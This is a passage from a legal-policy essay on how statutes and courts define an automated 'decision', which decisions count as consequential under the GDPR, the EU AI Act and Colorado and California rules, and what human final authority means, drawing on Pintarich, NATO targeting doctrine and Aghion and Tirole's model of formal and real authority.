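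The caseworker's score of 87 could be a decision by the same reasoning. A later court might limit the ruling to scores that pass from one organisation to another, since the argument about splitting concerned three parties. But the Court's reading of the word "decision" does not depend on a third party, so an office that runs its own software should not count on such a limit.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

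Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, spoke to Pintarich and recorded that he would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, but did not read the letter before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of 839,115.43 dollars, including interest, which was about 318,000 dollars less than the account showed. Pintarich had asked for written terms so that he could borrow the money. His bank lent it to him after seeing the letter, and he paid on the due date. In 2016 the office waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power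 to waive the interest and could not decide again.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would clear his whole account, but they ruled against him. They held that to make a decision of this kind, an official must reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The official, Celantano, had never reached a conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but they thought such mix-ups would be rare. They also accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal question.

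Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that officials usually decide in this way but thought the description might soon be out of date, since Australian agencies already use automated systems for bulk decisions. Some statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, expressly let a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. A dog catcher who issued a tax demand would fail that test. Celantano passed it, because the office had assigned him the request and he had the authority to grant it. Kerr saw no difference between this case and that of an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong text and signs it unread. If an agency could disown its letters because of what an officer had or hadn't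 been thinking, nobody, including banks, could rely on them.

The majority's test could leave the claimant worse off, though it may appeal to supporters of human final authority because a denial that no human considered would not be a decision. If the caseworker clicks "deny" without thinking about the claim, her click is not a decision under this test, so the claim is still open and the claimant doesn't know it. A tribunal that can review only "decisions" might turn the claimant away. The test also makes the outcome depend on evidence that the agency controls. Celantano's notes supported his account, but he was also the main witness to his own thoughts, and his employer benefited from what he said.

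A statute could avoid this by treating every denial the agency sends as a decision, however the agency produced it, and separately requiring a human to consider the claim. A denial sent without that consideration would then be an unlawful decision that the claimant could challenge. Kerr's reasoning supports this approach. He distinguished a valid decision from a "purported" one, which may be defective but often has practical effect until a court sets it aside.

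### Which act is the decision to strike?

Armed forces divide their decisions among far more people. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on NATO doctrine, training courses and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to describe how Western forces choose what to attack. Before the process starts, NATO's political council decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles. Six phases follow, which can overlap and repeat:

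1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff analyse the enemy's systems, check the intelligence and the law on each possible target, and present a list for the commander's approval.
3. Planners match weapons to the targets and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions in detail, find the targets and attack.
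6. Staff assess the results and use them to adjust the objectives.

Debates about autonomous weapons focus on the fifth phase, although the analysis in the second phase can take many months. Ekelhof argues that software used to sort intelligence may influence who gets attacked at least as much as software inside a weapon does, because it determines what the people approving targets see. One of her examples, which closely resembles the munition case, is an American project to find mobile missile launchers and alert analysts when one shifts to a threatening posture.

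In the munition case, the council approved ballistic missiles as a type of target, the commander approved attacks on launchers in the area, and a planner chose a weapon that searches for targets. The operator launched it, and the munition found a match and dived. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, quoted in Heller (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets "without further operator input after activation", even if an operator can override it. By that definition, the munition selected its target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that such broad definitions cover many existing loitering munitions. On Ekelhof's account, people started selecting the target before the campaign's first phase. The definition and Ekelhof's account are compatible, because people selected the type of target and the munition selected the vehicle.

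The human decisions before launch, which a defender of the munition can point to, are a weaker safeguard here than for a missile fired at a known building. Staff can check whether a building is a barracks and who lives next to it, but they cannot make such checks on a launcher nobody has found yet. Ekelhof's account mainly concerns targets that planners identify ahead of time, so it does not prove that people have made an equally informed choice about this launcher.

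Roorda (2015) concludes in *NATO's Targeting Process* that a state may lawfully use such weapons in many situations if it follows steps like NATO's and humans still decide when and how to employ them. This makes the launch the decision to strike, which is reasonable insofar as, if the munition has no radio link, the launch was the operator's last chance to prevent the attack. But no human decided to strike this vehicle, and whether the decision to launch is enough depends on what a person may authorise in advance.

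### Four hard cases

*The applicant no human sees.* An employer receives 2,000 applications, software ranks them, and recruiters read the top 100. However carefully they read those, no human looks at the other 1,900. Binns and Veale list among the complications of Article 22 that an organisation can give adequate human attention overall and still automate the outcome for some people. A law should therefore count decisions by person and not by recruitment round. The ranking ended the process for each of the 1,900, much like the e-recruiting without human intervention that the GDPR's preamble gives as an example. The case is less clear if the recruiters are free to read the 101st application but never do, because the software then excludes nobody and the cut-off is only the recruiters' habit.

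*The threshold set once.* Suppose the welfare office automatically denies every claim that scores above 80. The official who chose 80 may have thought hard about it, but the software then applies her choice to a million claims, and it would be a stretch to call the results a million human decisions. The trial judge in *Pintarich* held that deciding a request meant turning one's attention to it and to the reasons given for it. The official cannot do that for claims nobody has made yet. Ekelhof describes a military equivalent, in which aircrew flick a "consent" switch at the start of a mission and the aircraft then releases flares by itself whenever it detects a threat.

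A law that covered only individual denials would leave out the person who sets the threshold, who has the most power in the office. If one per cent of claims fall on each point of the scale, lowering the threshold from 80 to 78 adds 20,000 denials, more than a caseworker who handles sixty files a day gets through in a year. It makes sense to treat the choice of threshold as a policy decision with its own duties, and each denial as an automated decision about a person.

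If the software puts the woman's claim at the back of the queue and no one ever reaches it, no letter goes out and no official clicks anything or reaches a conclusion. Courts can sometimes still infer a refusal. In *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome* (2015), which the judges discussed in *Pintarich*, two organisations wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. A Western Australian court held that by granting one application the shire had also refused the other, even without considering that refusal separately. This reasoning would help a claimant if the office had a fixed number of grants and gave the last one to someone else, but not if the queue was just slow.

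Legislatures can set a deadline after which the law treats an agency's silence as a refusal, as Australia's Freedom of Information Act does. The applicant can then appeal, although no human decided to refuse. A legislature that wanted a human decision would have to require someone to consider the application by a certain date.

When the caseworker is on the loop, the software's denials go out unless she withdraws them by the next evening. Suppose she reads one denial, agrees with it and leaves it alone, but never looks at a second. Both letters go out, and the office's records of them may be identical. Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, it is doubtful that she decided either claim, because she reached a conclusion on only one and performed no outward act on either. Kerr would probably treat both letters as the agency's decisions, which protects the claimants' right to challenge them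 but doesn't show whether a human considered them. The office could require her to confirm each denial. She might still confirm without reading, but there would be an act recorded with her name and the time. The office would also lose much of the speed it wanted from the default.

### Three legal answers

A legislature could define the decision as the last act in the chain, the act that determines the outcome, or every act that materially shapes it. The table applies each definition to the examples.

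| Example | Last act | Determining act | Every material act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker denies a claim scored 87 | Her denial | The score, if she relies on it heavily | Threshold, score and denial |
| Applicant no human sees | The exclusion | The ranking | Choice of criteria, ranking and exclusion |
| Threshold set once | Each automatic denial | Arguably the choice of threshold | Both |
| Claim nobody opens | None, unless the law sets a deadline | The place in the queue | The place in the queue and perhaps staffing |
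| Denial nobody withdraws | The end of the withdrawal period | The software's denial | The denial and the failure to withdraw it |
| Search munition | The dive | The launch or the match | Everything from the approved target set to the dive |

The last act is usually the easiest to find and to date. Under Australia's main federal judicial review statute, courts similarly look for a decision that is generally "final or operative and determinative", and a conclusion reached along the way ordinarily doesn't qualify. But defining the decision as the last act lets an organisation put a person at that step and leave the earlier ones unregulated, even if they have removed most of her options. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, studied recent battlefield experience and similarly concluded that a narrow focus on the trigger pull would fail to protect civilians adequately.

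The drafter must also avoid defining a decision as "the last human act". People build and switch on every automated system, so there is always a last human act. Under that definition, a machine could never make a decision, and an army could call the launch of any weapon the human decision to strike, however long the weapon then searched for a target.

Defining the decision as the determining act follows the SCHUFA ruling and puts the legal duties closer to whoever has real control over the outcome. Its main drawback is uncertainty. A caseworker's habits may change while the software stays the same, and the score would then become a decision, or stop being one, without anyone at the software company knowing. To show that a score was the decision, a claimant would need figures that only the office has on how caseworkers treat similar scores. There may also be no single determining act. If a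 claim fails only when the score is high and the caseworker agrees, the denial depends on both.

Davis and Schwemer, writing before the SCHUFA ruling, favour a definition close to the third. They would count recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result, and they apply this to an imagined tool that finds similar past cases for a welfare official. They consider it absurd that an organisation could avoid Article 22 by including a person whose involvement makes no practical difference. They acknowledge the objection that "solely" would then mean little, because almost any automated recommendation would itself be a solely automated decision. Organisations would also have many more decisions to explain.

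The third definition creates a further problem for human final authority. A law that required a human to settle every act that shapes an outcome would forbid all automated scoring, even where it helped a caseworker notice something she had missed. Counting many acts as decisions can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because if the planner, the commander and the operator all decided to strike, each can blame the others. Ekelhof observes that a long chain of decisions gives people more opportunities to check each other, but she warns that carelessly adding autonomous technology to it could lead to a lack of accountability.

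It seems best to define a "decision" as the last act, provided that this includes acts by machines and the expiry of deadlines. This definition gives the claimant a definite event to challenge. The statute can also regulate scoring, ranking and the setting of thresholds by name, with duties suited to each, such as explaining a score or publishing a threshold. SCHUFA would owe OQ an explanation because it produced a score, whatever the bank did with it. But such a list covers only the techniques its drafters knew about. If the welfare office replaced its scores with a language model's summary of each claim, the summary might influence the caseworker just as much, but the legislature would have to amend the list to cover it.

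## Which decisions count as consequential

Even if the law treats only the last act as the decision, a large organisation performs thousands of such acts a day, and most hardly matter to anyone. Drafters who want a human involved only in serious decisions therefore need a threshold. Some describe the effect a decision must have, some list the fields or uses that count, and some require organisations to assess each system and assign it an impact level.

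### The effects test

The test in Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a decision has "legal effects" or "similarly significantly affects" a person. Europe's data protection authorities explained both phrases in joint guidelines in 2018. Their examples of legal effects include the cancellation of a contract, the refusal of housing benefit and the denial of citizenship. Other effects must be "sufficiently great or important to be worthy of attention", which is hardly more precise than "significant". More helpfully, the authorities mentioned prolonged or permanent impact, exclusion and discrimination, and gave credit, health care, jobs and university places as examples. They thought that targeted advertising would usually not qualify, but that repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble might.

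Courts have disagreed about which effects are significant enough for Article 22 to apply. In 2021 Amsterdam's district court held that Uber's automated matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough, but the city's appeal court held in 2023 that it did. In 2024 the district court applied Article 22 to the social network X, which had automatically made Danny Mekić's account harder to find. He relied on the account for his work.

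The legislators who passed the GDPR in 2016 would probably not have listed either practice, but its open wording let judges apply it to both. However, neither Uber nor its drivers could have known in 2021 whether the law covered the company's software, and that uncertainty is hard to defend if Uber faces a large fine.

### The AI Act's list and its exemptions

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Systems intended for these uses are "high-risk", and the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them have extra duties. Many entries are narrow. One covers systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. Another covers "risk assessment and pricing", but only for life and health insurance,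 so AI that prices motor insurance is outside the category.

Article 6(3) takes some of these systems out again. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
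- improve the result of work that a human has already finished;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

No system qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or finances. The welfare office's score of 87 is a profile, so the software would be high-risk however the caseworker used it. This makes the list stricter than the phrase "materially influencing" suggests. For systems that don't profile anyone, the supplier decides whether the exemption applies and documents its reasons, even though it has an interest in claiming the exemption.

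The duties attached to the list were due to start in August 2026, but the part of the Digital Omnibus package that amends the AI Act entered into force in July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Colorado's two definitions

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, but repealed it before it took effect. Under the law, a decision was consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer got education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A decision had to be in one of these eight fields and also pass an effects test much like the GDPR's.

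Governor Jared Polis signed the bill only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and companies worried about the cost. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the legislature moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, and it repeatedly failed to agree on amendments. Polis convened a working group in autumn 2025. Legislators adopted most of its proposal as Senate Bill 26-189, which he signed on 14 May 2026.

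The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a "decision, determination, or action made about a consumer" that relates to the provision of something in a "covered domain", or to the consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for it. The definition no longer contains the words "similarly significant". Legislators dropped legal services, leaving seven domains, and limited employment to work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which excludes independent contractors.

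Under a separate test for prices and terms, a less favourable one counts as consequential if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter someone's access. How this applies to insurance is less clear, because the legislature defined that domain as including "pricing". An insurer could argue that a higher premium counts only if it makes cover unaffordable, and a customer could reply that the domain already includes any decision about pricing.

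The Colorado General Assembly then excluded a number of activities, including routine scheduling, customer service triage, advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. The last of these may well describe Michigan's MIDAS program. Legislators had a reason to exclude fraud prevention, since a bank that explains its fraud checks helps people get round them. But an accusation of fraud can do a claimant more harm than an ordinary refusal.

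The bill also partly covers the language model that summarises claims instead of scoring them. A tool used "solely" to summarise information for human review is not automated decision-making technology. A separate exclusion for summaries applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. A welfare office would cite the word "solely", and a claimant would point out that leaving her medical letter out of the summary is in effect an inference about what matters.

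### How much must the software contribute?

By autumn 2026, one of the main disputes in Colorado was how strongly software must influence a decision before the law applies. The 2024 act covered software that was a "substantial factor", meaning it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The 2026 act covers software whose output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis factor") and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

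The National Law Review describes this as a higher threshold. That seems right, because the earlier law required only a capacity to change the result. It is also harder to prove, since a caseworker who followed a score can always say she would have denied the claim anyway.

In October the Colorado Department of Law proposed a presumption to deal with this. If a decision-maker sees a tool's score or recommendation and her decision matches it, the law would presume that the tool materially influenced her. The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a tool that scores candidates for promotion, where the presumption would hold even if the manager interviewed everyone and read their files. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected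 that parts of the draft went beyond the statute and asked the department to narrow the presumption. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

The presumption would catch some managers who reached their own view and agreed with the software. It is still reasonable, because the employer has the records that could rebut it and the employee doesn't. Catching too many decisions also imposes a fairly small burden when the consequence is a notice, an explanation and, on request, a review. The presumption would be harder to justify if the law required a human to make every covered decision from scratch.

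The department adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026. They clarify that the list's financial or lending services include loan servicing and debt collection, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A week later, Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explained that the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion on the rules, which become final twenty days after publication.

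The act applies from 1 January 2027, but it may not be enforceable then. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 act it replaces in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side, alleging a violation of constitutional equal protection. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the resulting court order also covers the new act. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that request and cannot punish earlier violations.

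### California's shorter list

California's privacy regulator considered an effects test but dropped it. Its 2023 draft rules applied to decisions with a "legal or similarly significant" impact, according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*, and a later draft replaced this phrase with "significant decisions". Lenders wanted the older phrase back, and their trade group AFSA (2025) asked in a comment letter for a definition closer to the GDPR's, limited to fully automated processes. Lenders may have preferred the vaguer wording because it would have come with a narrower definition of the technology.

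In the final version, a significant decision is one that results in the "provision or denial" of lending, housing, education, work or its pay, or health care. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the definition during drafting. It also removed the words "access to", so a decision that delays someone or puts obstacles in her way may no longer count. The allocation of work now counts only for employees. The agency said it made most of these cuts to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time", and it did not argue that insurance decisions matter less than lending decisions.

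Some of the agency's changes made the list more exact without shortening it much. The agency drew on existing statutes to define housing, lending and health care. In the passages on education and work, it replaced "includes" with "means", which turns a set of examples into a closed list. It also exempted software that grants or refuses housing based only on whether a home is vacant and the payment has arrived.

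Whether a decision is regulated can also depend on the size of the business. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, have data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. So California can regulate a large letting agency's refusal to rent to a family but not a small agency's, even though the effect on the family is the same. Colorado has no such threshold. Both states' duties begin on 1 January 2027.

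### Graded assessments in Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government has used a graded assessment since 2020. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants software to make administrative decisions, or to help officials make them, must first complete a questionnaire. It covers the people affected, the data, the design of the system and the likely consequences, and the department must publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels:

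| Level | Likely impact on rights, health or economic interests | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

The duties increase with the level, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. This works better than a single threshold because a department can automate small decisions while acknowledging that they have some effect.

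However, the score partly depends on how well the department has prepared. Each level covers about a quarter of a percentage scale. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards such as consultation and data checks, it may deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. A benefits system that scored 58 per cent would fall from Level III to Level II. Claimants would lose the guarantee of a human decision, although a wrongful denial would hurt them just as much. Testing may make such denials rarer, which is a good reason to relax some duties, but not the requirement for a human decision if the human is there to hear the claimant or to answer for the result.

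The US federal government puts consequential uses of AI in a single category, "high-impact". In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. The memorandum combines this effects test with a list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can decide after an assessment that a listed use does not meet the definition.

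The words "principal basis" exclude much that Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" would include. Suppose a caseworker gives equal weight to a score, an interview and a doctor's letter. The score is more than trivial, but an agency could fairly say it was not a principal basis for her decision. In both countries, the body that wants to use the software also assesses its own use, though in Canada outsiders can at least read its answers and dispute them.

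### Six cases under each technique

Six cases show how the definitions differ in practice. A bank refuses a mortgage. A delivery app cuts an independent contractor's shifts from five a week to three. A motor insurer charges a driver 30 per cent more than her neighbour. A public education authority gives a child a place at a school her parents did not choose. A social network moves a user's posts down its feed. Military software proposes a vehicle as a target, and an officer approves it. This section assumes that software makes the first five decisions without human involvement, so that the rules limited to such decisions can apply.

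| Case | GDPR | Colorado | California | EU AI Act | Canada and OMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage refused | Yes | Yes | Listed, but most of the data are exempt | Yes | Only if a federal body lends |
| Contractor's shifts cut | Probably | No | Probably not | Yes, if based on her behaviour or traits | No |
| Motor insurance price raised | Only if the price is prohibitive | Arguable | No | No | Only if a federal body insures |
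| Public school place | Yes | Listed, but probably not for public schools | No | Yes | Only if a federal body runs the school |
| Posts ranked lower | Rarely | No | No | No, unless meant to influence votes | No |
| Military target nominated | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the mortgage is covered almost everywhere, and even there a law may cover less than its list suggests. California's rules list lending, but the privacy act they are based on exempts personal information that financial institutions collect under a federal banking statute, which is most of what a mortgage lender uses.

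The contractor's case depends on her legal status. California's rules would cover a cut in her rate of pay but not, it seems, a cut in her shifts, because the regulator limited coverage of work allocation to employees. Colorado's law doesn't cover her at all. Annex III refers to "work-related relationships", which is broad enough to include her. Under the GDPR, the Uber appeal ruling would help her, though a court might treat the loss of two shifts differently from the way an app distributes every job.

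Under the European authorities' guidelines, personalised prices could have a significant effect if they are high enough to bar someone from a service. An extra 30 per cent on a car insurance premium probably wouldn't meet that test, unless the driver is poor and needs the car for work, so the same increase could be significant for her but not for her neighbour.

The school place and the welfare denial raise a different problem, which is whether the act covers government bodies. Colorado's list includes education and "essential government services and public benefits". But the department said in a cover letter with its October draft that the act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The act's duties fall on any "person doing business in Colorado", which a welfare office arguably is not. If the department is right,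 the caseworker who denies the claim scored 87 has no duties under the act, even though the list names public benefits. But the Colorado General Assembly allowed education providers to comply through a "district complaint or appeal process", which suggests that it expected the act to bind school districts.

Choosing a military target is at least as consequential as refusing a mortgage, but it is missing from every column because of who makes the decision. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the Canadian and American rules exempt national security systems, and the state laws regulate consumer matters. None of these rules therefore guide the munition's operator, and the states that want to regulate his decision have had to use the law of war.

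### Harms that add up, appear late or cannot be undone

All three techniques treat decisions as separate events. Suppose the delivery app offers the contractor 2 per cent less work each week than the week before. After 26 weeks she has lost 41 per cent of her work, but no weekly cut would count as significant under an effects test, and a company assessing the weekly cut would give it the lowest grade. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* makes this objection to California's rules. Software that times a warehouse worker's every task may shape her working life without producing any output that would count as a significant decision under the rules. The rules also let an employer that makes more than four such decisions about a worker in a year give her a statistical summary instead of explaining each one, so the workers subject to the most automated decisions learn the least about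 their own cases.

A drafter could count related decisions together, for instance by covering any series that cuts someone's earnings by at least a quarter within six months. That would give the contractor something to challenge. The company could keep the cut to 24 per cent, and could argue that demand had fallen or that she had turned work down. Such a clause therefore needs records of what the software offered her as well as what she earned.

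How serious a decision is may also become clear only later. A couple refused a mortgage may find another lender the next morning, or they may lose the house. The bank has to know its duties before either happens, so the law has to depend on the likely effects of that type of decision. Annex III does this through a system's intended purpose, Canada through its questionnaire, and Colorado through the words "reasonably likely" in its test for prices. The GDPR's wording is less helpful because "significantly affects him or her" refers to one person, and regulators have had to supply the typical cases.

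Colorado partly avoids the problem by requiring a general notice before the decision, but an explanation and the chance of human review only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or materially worse terms. Companies therefore don't have to review decisions that nobody minds. But this protects people only when the result looks bad at the time. If software approves a loan that the borrower cannot repay, the approval is not an adverse outcome, so she gets neither an explanation nor a review, even if she later loses her home.

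Of the three techniques, only the graded assessment in its Canadian form gives much weight to whether a decision can be undone. The European guidelines mention permanent impact as one sign of significance, and the AI Act makes reversibility a factor when the European Commission considers adding uses to Annex III, but a listed use has the same status however long its errors last. Canada's levels are also flawed, because they pair more severe harms with longer-lasting ones. A family denied emergency shelter for one night suffers a brief but serious harm. A mistaken note on a tax file may remain for decades and have only trivial effects.

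Reversibility also depends on how fast the institution corrects its mistakes. An authority can easily undo a wrong school place in August, but by the following June the child has spent a year there. A drafter could therefore treat any decision as irreversible if the ordinary appeal takes longer than the harm. The test would be fairly easy to apply, since an agency knows how long its appeals take, and it would give slow agencies a reason to speed up.

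### Do lists buy precision at the price of gaps?

Listing the covered fields makes a law more precise, but less so than it seems to. A Colorado bank knows that lending is covered, while Uber had no such certainty about its matching software in 2021. But the bank doesn't know for certain whether its software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, and it needed further rules to learn that debt collection counts as lending. The list specifies which fields the law covers, and a general standard determines how much influence the software must have. The AI Act is divided the same way, except that its rule on profiling settles many of the cases that "materially influencing" would leave open.

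Some of the gaps were deliberate choices, not results of using a list. California's regulator included insurance decisions in its draft, then removed them to make things easier for businesses. Colorado's legislators left out contractors. An effects test makes such exclusions harder because it doesn't name categories that a lobbyist could get deleted. But a list lets everyone see what the legislature left out, and voters can object.

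Other gaps arise because drafters failed to foresee a use, and a power to amend the list can close these. The AI Act lets the Commission add uses, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission could probably add motor insurance, which falls under essential services, but it could hardly add the ranking of social media posts in general, because that falls under none of the eight areas.

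Colorado's 2024 definition required a decision both to be on a list and to pass an effects test, so the law had the gaps of a list and the uncertainty of an effects test. The two would work better as alternatives. Any decision of a listed type would count, without argument about its effect on the particular person, and so would an unlisted decision with a comparable effect. For an unlisted decision, the organisation would owe the contractor an explanation and a review, but it would not face a fine until a regulator had added that type of decision to the list. She could therefore challenge the loss of her shifts at once, and the delivery company would have fair warning before it had to pay a penalty.

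## What it means to have final authority

Once a law has specified which decisions are serious enough to need a human, it has to state what that human can do about them. Bills and declarations often promise a human "the final say", but the phrase covers at least six separate powers, which organisations often give to different people.

### Six powers in one phrase

| Power | Welfare office | Search munition |
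|---|---|---|
| Start | Opening an inquiry into a claim | Ordering a search of the area |
| Approve | Entering a denial before it takes effect | Permitting the dive |
| Veto | Withdrawing a denial before the post leaves | Aborting the dive |
| Change | Granting part of the claim instead | Sending the munition to another vehicle |
| Reverse later | Restoring the benefit on appeal | None after impact |
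| Set policy | Choosing 80 as the threshold | Approving launchers as a type of target |

The caseworker is "in the loop" if denials need her approval, and "on the loop" if she can only veto them. If she is ill for a day, no denials go out under the approval rule, but all of them go out under the veto rule.

Someone's approval may also be required even when they have little choice about giving it. Every bill that the UK Parliament passes needs royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. A veto also doesn't let its holder change a proposal. The US president can reject a bill but not rewrite it, and two-thirds of each house of Congress can pass it anyway. A caseworker with a similar power might send back a recommendation to deny a claim and receive the same one a week later, in which case she has only delayed the denial.

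The power to set policy can leave the other powers with little effect. The official who set the threshold at 80 never opens a file and may not have the computer permissions to deny a claim. But if she tells caseworkers to deny every claim above 80 unless the claimant produces new documents, they lose most of their power to change the outcome, though they still sign the decisions.

Whether a decision is final depends on who else can act afterwards. The caseworker's denial may be final within the office, but a tribunal can replace it, a higher court can overturn the tribunal, and the legislature can change the rules. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final", and even that court sometimes overrules itself. The claimant needs her appeal, so a drafter who gives a caseworker final authority can hardly mean that nobody may revisit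 the denial. A more workable rule is that a denial has no effect until a particular person has settled it.

Letting a human hear appeals is a poor substitute for human authority before a decision takes effect. If software sends out denials directly and 5 per cent of claimants appeal, the software's decision is final for the other 95 per cent. The munition's victims cannot appeal, so any human authority over the strike has to come before the impact.

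### Formal and real authority

A person can have all six powers and still not control what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may be dominated by top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

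In their model, a superior (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") consider several projects that look identical until someone investigates. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each of them has a favourite project, and the two favourites may differ. Only the superior has the right to choose. There are three possible outcomes:

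- With probability *E*, she is informed and picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, he is informed and she is not, so she accepts his proposal.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither of them knows anything and they do nothing.

In the second case the subordinate has real authority, even though the superior could overrule him. She accepts his proposal because at least one of the projects would be very bad for her and she might pick it if she chose blindly, whereas his favourite is at least partly in her interest. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible for someone who knows nothing about a file. A law that simply required an uninformed caseworker to use her independent judgment would probably lead to worse decisions, or to the same decisions with more paperwork.

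To apply this to the welfare office, suppose the caseworker needs 30 minutes to review a file properly and works seven hours a day. She reviews as many files as she can and signs the rest unread. Suppose also that the software has a sound basis for its recommendation in 90 per cent of files, so *e* is 0.9. These figures are illustrative.

| Files a day | *E* | Only the software is informed, (1 − *E*)*e* | Neither is informed |
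|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 140 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Her contract and her right to grant any claim are the same in every row. But at 60 files a day, she controls 14 outcomes and the software controls about 41, and neither understands the remaining five or so. If a manager raises her caseload from 14 to 60, most of her authority passes to the software, even though the office's rules haven't changed.

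Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where a project loses value with time, Aghion and Tirole find that a superior with a short deadline investigates less and is more likely to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal. An operator with eight seconds to abort a dive has an *E* close to zero, unless he can recognise the vehicle at a glance.

They also consider a superior who lets the subordinate go ahead and can reverse his decision later, at some burden to herself. She reverses it only when the mistake would hurt her more than the reversal would. If reopening a denial takes a caseworker two hours, she will probably leave small errors alone even when she notices them. The power to reverse is therefore weaker in practice than the power to approve, even if a statute describes both as final authority.

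Software differs from the model's subordinate in ways that mostly make the problem worse. The subordinate recommends his favourite option because it helps his career or saves him work. Scoring software has no such interests, but the people who choose its objective may. For example, a contractor whom the agency pays for each fraud detected would want a low threshold for flagging cases.

The subordinate also works harder when his superior interferes less, because his findings are more likely to count. This is a benefit of overload, and the model implies that a well-run organisation always gives a superior somewhat more to supervise than she can handle. But the software's scores don't become more accurate when the caseworker stops reading files. The welfare office saves on wages but loses control, and it doesn't get the extra effort that might have made the loss worthwhile.

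Finally, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, since a blind recommendation might hurt him too. Software often scores every file, even those it is poorly suited to. When it does, it also decides the files in the table's last column, which brings its share to 77 per cent at 60 files a day, and some of those decisions are little better than guesses. The office could reduce the problem by having the software forward unusual files without a score.

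### "The one who decides must hear"

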